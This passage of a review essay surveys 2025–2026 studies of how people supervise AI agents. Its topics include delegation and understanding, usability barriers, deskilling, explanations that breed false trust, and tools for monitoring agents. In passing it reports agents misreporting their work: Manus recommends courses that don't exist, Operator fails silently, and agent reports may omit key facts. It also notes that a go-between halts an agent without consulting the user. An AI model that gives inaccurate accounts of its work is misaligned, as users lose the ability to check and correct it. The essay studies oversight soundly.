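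Iqbal and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who left the implementation to the agent averaged 52 percent for validity, compared with 62 percent for those who steered it themselves. The graders scored only the steps a participant had reached, so someone who never trained a model couldn't lose points for making it circular. That error was so common that the scoring could explain much of the ten-point difference. The scoring may also exaggerate the link between working slowly and understanding, because people who had built less had less to explain.

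The time limit also matters, because with a whole afternoon P20 might have finished his notebook and P13 might have asked what was in his own. Iqbal and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

The study had no comparison group working without an agent, so it can't show directly whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding. P13 probably couldn't have built the model himself, so the agent gave him work he didn't understand without reducing what he already knew, as happened with the shop owner and her new website. P16 presumably could have built one and would then have understood it, so the agent is more likely to have reduced his understanding.

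Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. The study can't fully separate trust from expertise, because the two tended to occur together and only one expert was sceptical of AI.

Novices also rated their own involvement about one point higher on the five-point scale than the researchers did, while experts' ratings were, on average, close to the researchers'. Participants were describing their usual work, which may differ from what they did in the study. Still, novices may overstate how closely they supervise their agents when a manager asks.

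### Holidays, slides and a budget

Data science is unfamiliar to most people, but *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* looked at everyday tasks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first reviewed what companies said 102 commercial agents were for, and found three main uses: operating other software, creating documents such as slides and websites, and finding and analysing information.

They then watched 31 people who had never used an agent, though most used generative AI every day. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, using either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

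The researchers chose simple tasks, which made success likely, and most people completed them reasonably well. People also liked the agents, with average usability ratings ranging from about 70 to 91 out of 100, according to the project page for *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents*. They therefore ran into the five barriers while using products they were generally pleased with.

People often didn't know what the agent could do or what they needed to do for it. When Operator prompted one participant to take control of its browser to sign in to Google Slides, she thought she had to make the slides herself. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," she said.

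The agents also acted as if users already trusted them, without giving users a reason to. One man planning a holiday noticed that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, and several people didn't want to give agents their passwords or let them make important decisions.

The third barrier was a rigid way of collaborating. A participant who asked for slides about bats received photographs with hardly any text. He complained that the agent seemed to treat him as an expert on bats, when he knew too little to give a talk from pictures alone.

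The agents communicated too much, and often in terms people didn't understand. Manus filled its log with entries such as "scrolling down" and "clicking element", and one participant couldn't tell whether these were normal or meant something had gone wrong. Some people ignored the log, while others wanted to follow it but couldn't find the important steps.

Finally, the agents were poor at detecting their own limits. Manus recommended courses that didn't exist, and Operator froze on websites for making slides without detecting that it couldn't use them. Many users didn't realise at first that Operator had failed, and some blamed themselves or their computer's settings.

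The bat slides are the clearest example of a gap in understanding, which the participant noticed because he imagined having to give the talk. People could judge most of the other results because they knew what they wanted from a holiday, but P13 had no similar knowledge to help him judge his model. The researchers never tested what participants understood, so the high ratings show only that people liked the agents and found them easy to use.

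Some of these problems may have been specific to 2025 products. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and Perplexity's newer agent often pauses to consult its user. The amount of communication may be harder to fix, since an agent that does more work has more to report.

### Skill that good results can hide

In interviews, 30 professionals of seven nationalities, from junior staff to leaders, described how AI had changed their work. They said they worked much faster and could do more things at once. But if AI takes over the routine tasks that teach beginners, junior employees may perform well from the start without developing the skills they will need when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

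Good results could hide this from her and her employer, because she has little reason to doubt her ability while her work is good, and her manager sees only the work. The company may discover the problem years later, when it needs experienced people to handle something its agents can't do. Possible precautions include taking AI away from time to time, having somebody else review tasks, and having employees solve some problems alone.

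Interviews are a weak way to test this argument, because people who don't notice that they lack a skill can't tell an interviewer about it. They can describe which tasks they no longer practise, but only a test without AI would show what they can't do.

The hiring assessment provides more direct evidence that results can mislead an employer. A recruiter who judged candidates by how complete their notebooks were would choose P13, who understood nothing in his, over P20, who understood everything. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that recruiters also look at how candidates worked with the agent and ask them to defend their choices in a short discussion. Five minutes of questions about the missing record of leavers would probably have distinguished the two.

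### Explaining more as users do less

If people don't know what to ask an agent, it could explain more without being asked. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) argues that users of agents need less routine conversation but more explanation, because agents take actions as well as giving answers. The paper proposes explaining three things: what the agent plans to do or has done at each step, what it has assumed or doesn't know, and how multiple agents divided the work and settled disagreements.

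Before starting the garden shop's forecast, an agent might say that it plans to leave out the landscaper's order as a one-off. Afterwards, it might report that it had to estimate the missing February figure. If several agents worked on the forecast, it might add that they all used the same spreadsheet, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Jang and Sundar worry that people will otherwise treat agreement among agents as confirmation, or trust an agent more because it is labeled a specialist.

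They tested none of this, and they recognise that too much explanation can overwhelm people. Iqbal and colleagues likewise propose smaller steps and compulsory check-ins, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers propose that users and agents agree on a plan before work begins. These ideas are also untested, but they respond to problems the researchers observed.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can increase trust without increasing understanding. To distinguish the two, researchers can check whether the explanation helps people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high-school graduates, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were generally too hard for them to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and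 earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
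| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the model's full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who saw the arguments for and against. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers of both kinds, but most of the increase was in right ones. With about 200 judgments per group, even the difference between 54 and 60 percent could easily be due to chance. People who saw the arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, so that design is promising where accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

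These were single answers to exam questions, whereas *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they saw the usual long list of steps and summaries. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as Jang and Sundar recommend. People found errors faster with this display and felt more confident, even though it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

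At work, people may not read such displays closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. It also points to a problem that arises before anyone reads an agent's report, which is that the report may leave out what the reader needs to know. If it omits the landscaper's order, the shop owner won't learn about the order by reading more closely.

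### A spoken go-between

Users might learn more if they could ask what an agent was doing. *Just a Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (Chen and Chen, July 2026) introduced JarvisBench to test an AI go-between that follows an agent's log, answers spoken questions about it and passes the user's advice back to the agent. The test used 34 tasks, including research, scheduling and work with files.

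The agents did better with the go-between. Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 64 to 76 percent, with 18 pieces of advice across all the tasks, and three other models gained between 5 and 12 points. In one task, an agent was about to overwrite an existing summary with its summary of a different paper. The go-between stopped it, and the agent saved the new summary under another name.

No people took part, however. A language model played the expert who gave advice, and another simulated a non-expert who asked questions such as whether a download had worked. An AI judge then scored how well the answers matched the agent's log or the original task. The best-performing go-betweens averaged about 4 out of 5 on questions about progress. They can therefore give the accurate answers a user would need to understand the work, but the study didn't test whether a person would ask the right questions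 or understand the answers.

Even the better task scores don't show that keeping a user informed helps. GPT-5.4 acted as both the go-between and the expert, so the agents may simply have benefited from a second model checking their work. In Chen and Chen's account of the nearly lost file, the go-between stops the agent without consulting anyone. A tool like this could prevent many mistakes without the user learning anything.

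### Using the wait

An agent often takes a few minutes, which is long enough to think about the work but awkward to use. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though participants mostly found its log hard to follow. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven said they looked at their phones or social media.

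In October, Pu and colleagues presented Sidecar, a second chat window that reads the agent's log while the user waits. It lists decisions the user's request left open, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions, but can't change the work. Sixteen people at a large technology company tried it while making short videos or simple web tools. Each did one task with Sidecar and a similar one without it, in varying order.

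Participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they used Sidecar, compared with 35 percent without it. They also felt more involved and thought they made more progress. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered decisions they didn't want, and one stepped in when he saw what kind of game it was building. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

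The evidence on understanding is less clear. Participants' median rating of how well they understood what the AI was doing rose from 4.5 to 5, and their rating of how much they noticed choices they hadn't asked for rose from 5 to 6. Neither change was statistically significant, but with 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Self-ratings can also be too high or too low, and Pu and colleagues didn't test whether participants could explain the finished work or find an error in it.

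Sidecar also showed how hard it is to choose what to explain. It pointed out real gaps in an algorithm to a designer who didn't code, but she found this irrelevant because she had left such matters to the agent. She wanted to hear about spacing and fonts. Jang and Sundar recommend letting users choose which explanations they see, but many people might choose as she did and hear nothing about the decisions they are least able to check. For example, the shop owner might ask to hear about the new website's colours and not learn that it stores card numbers unprotected.
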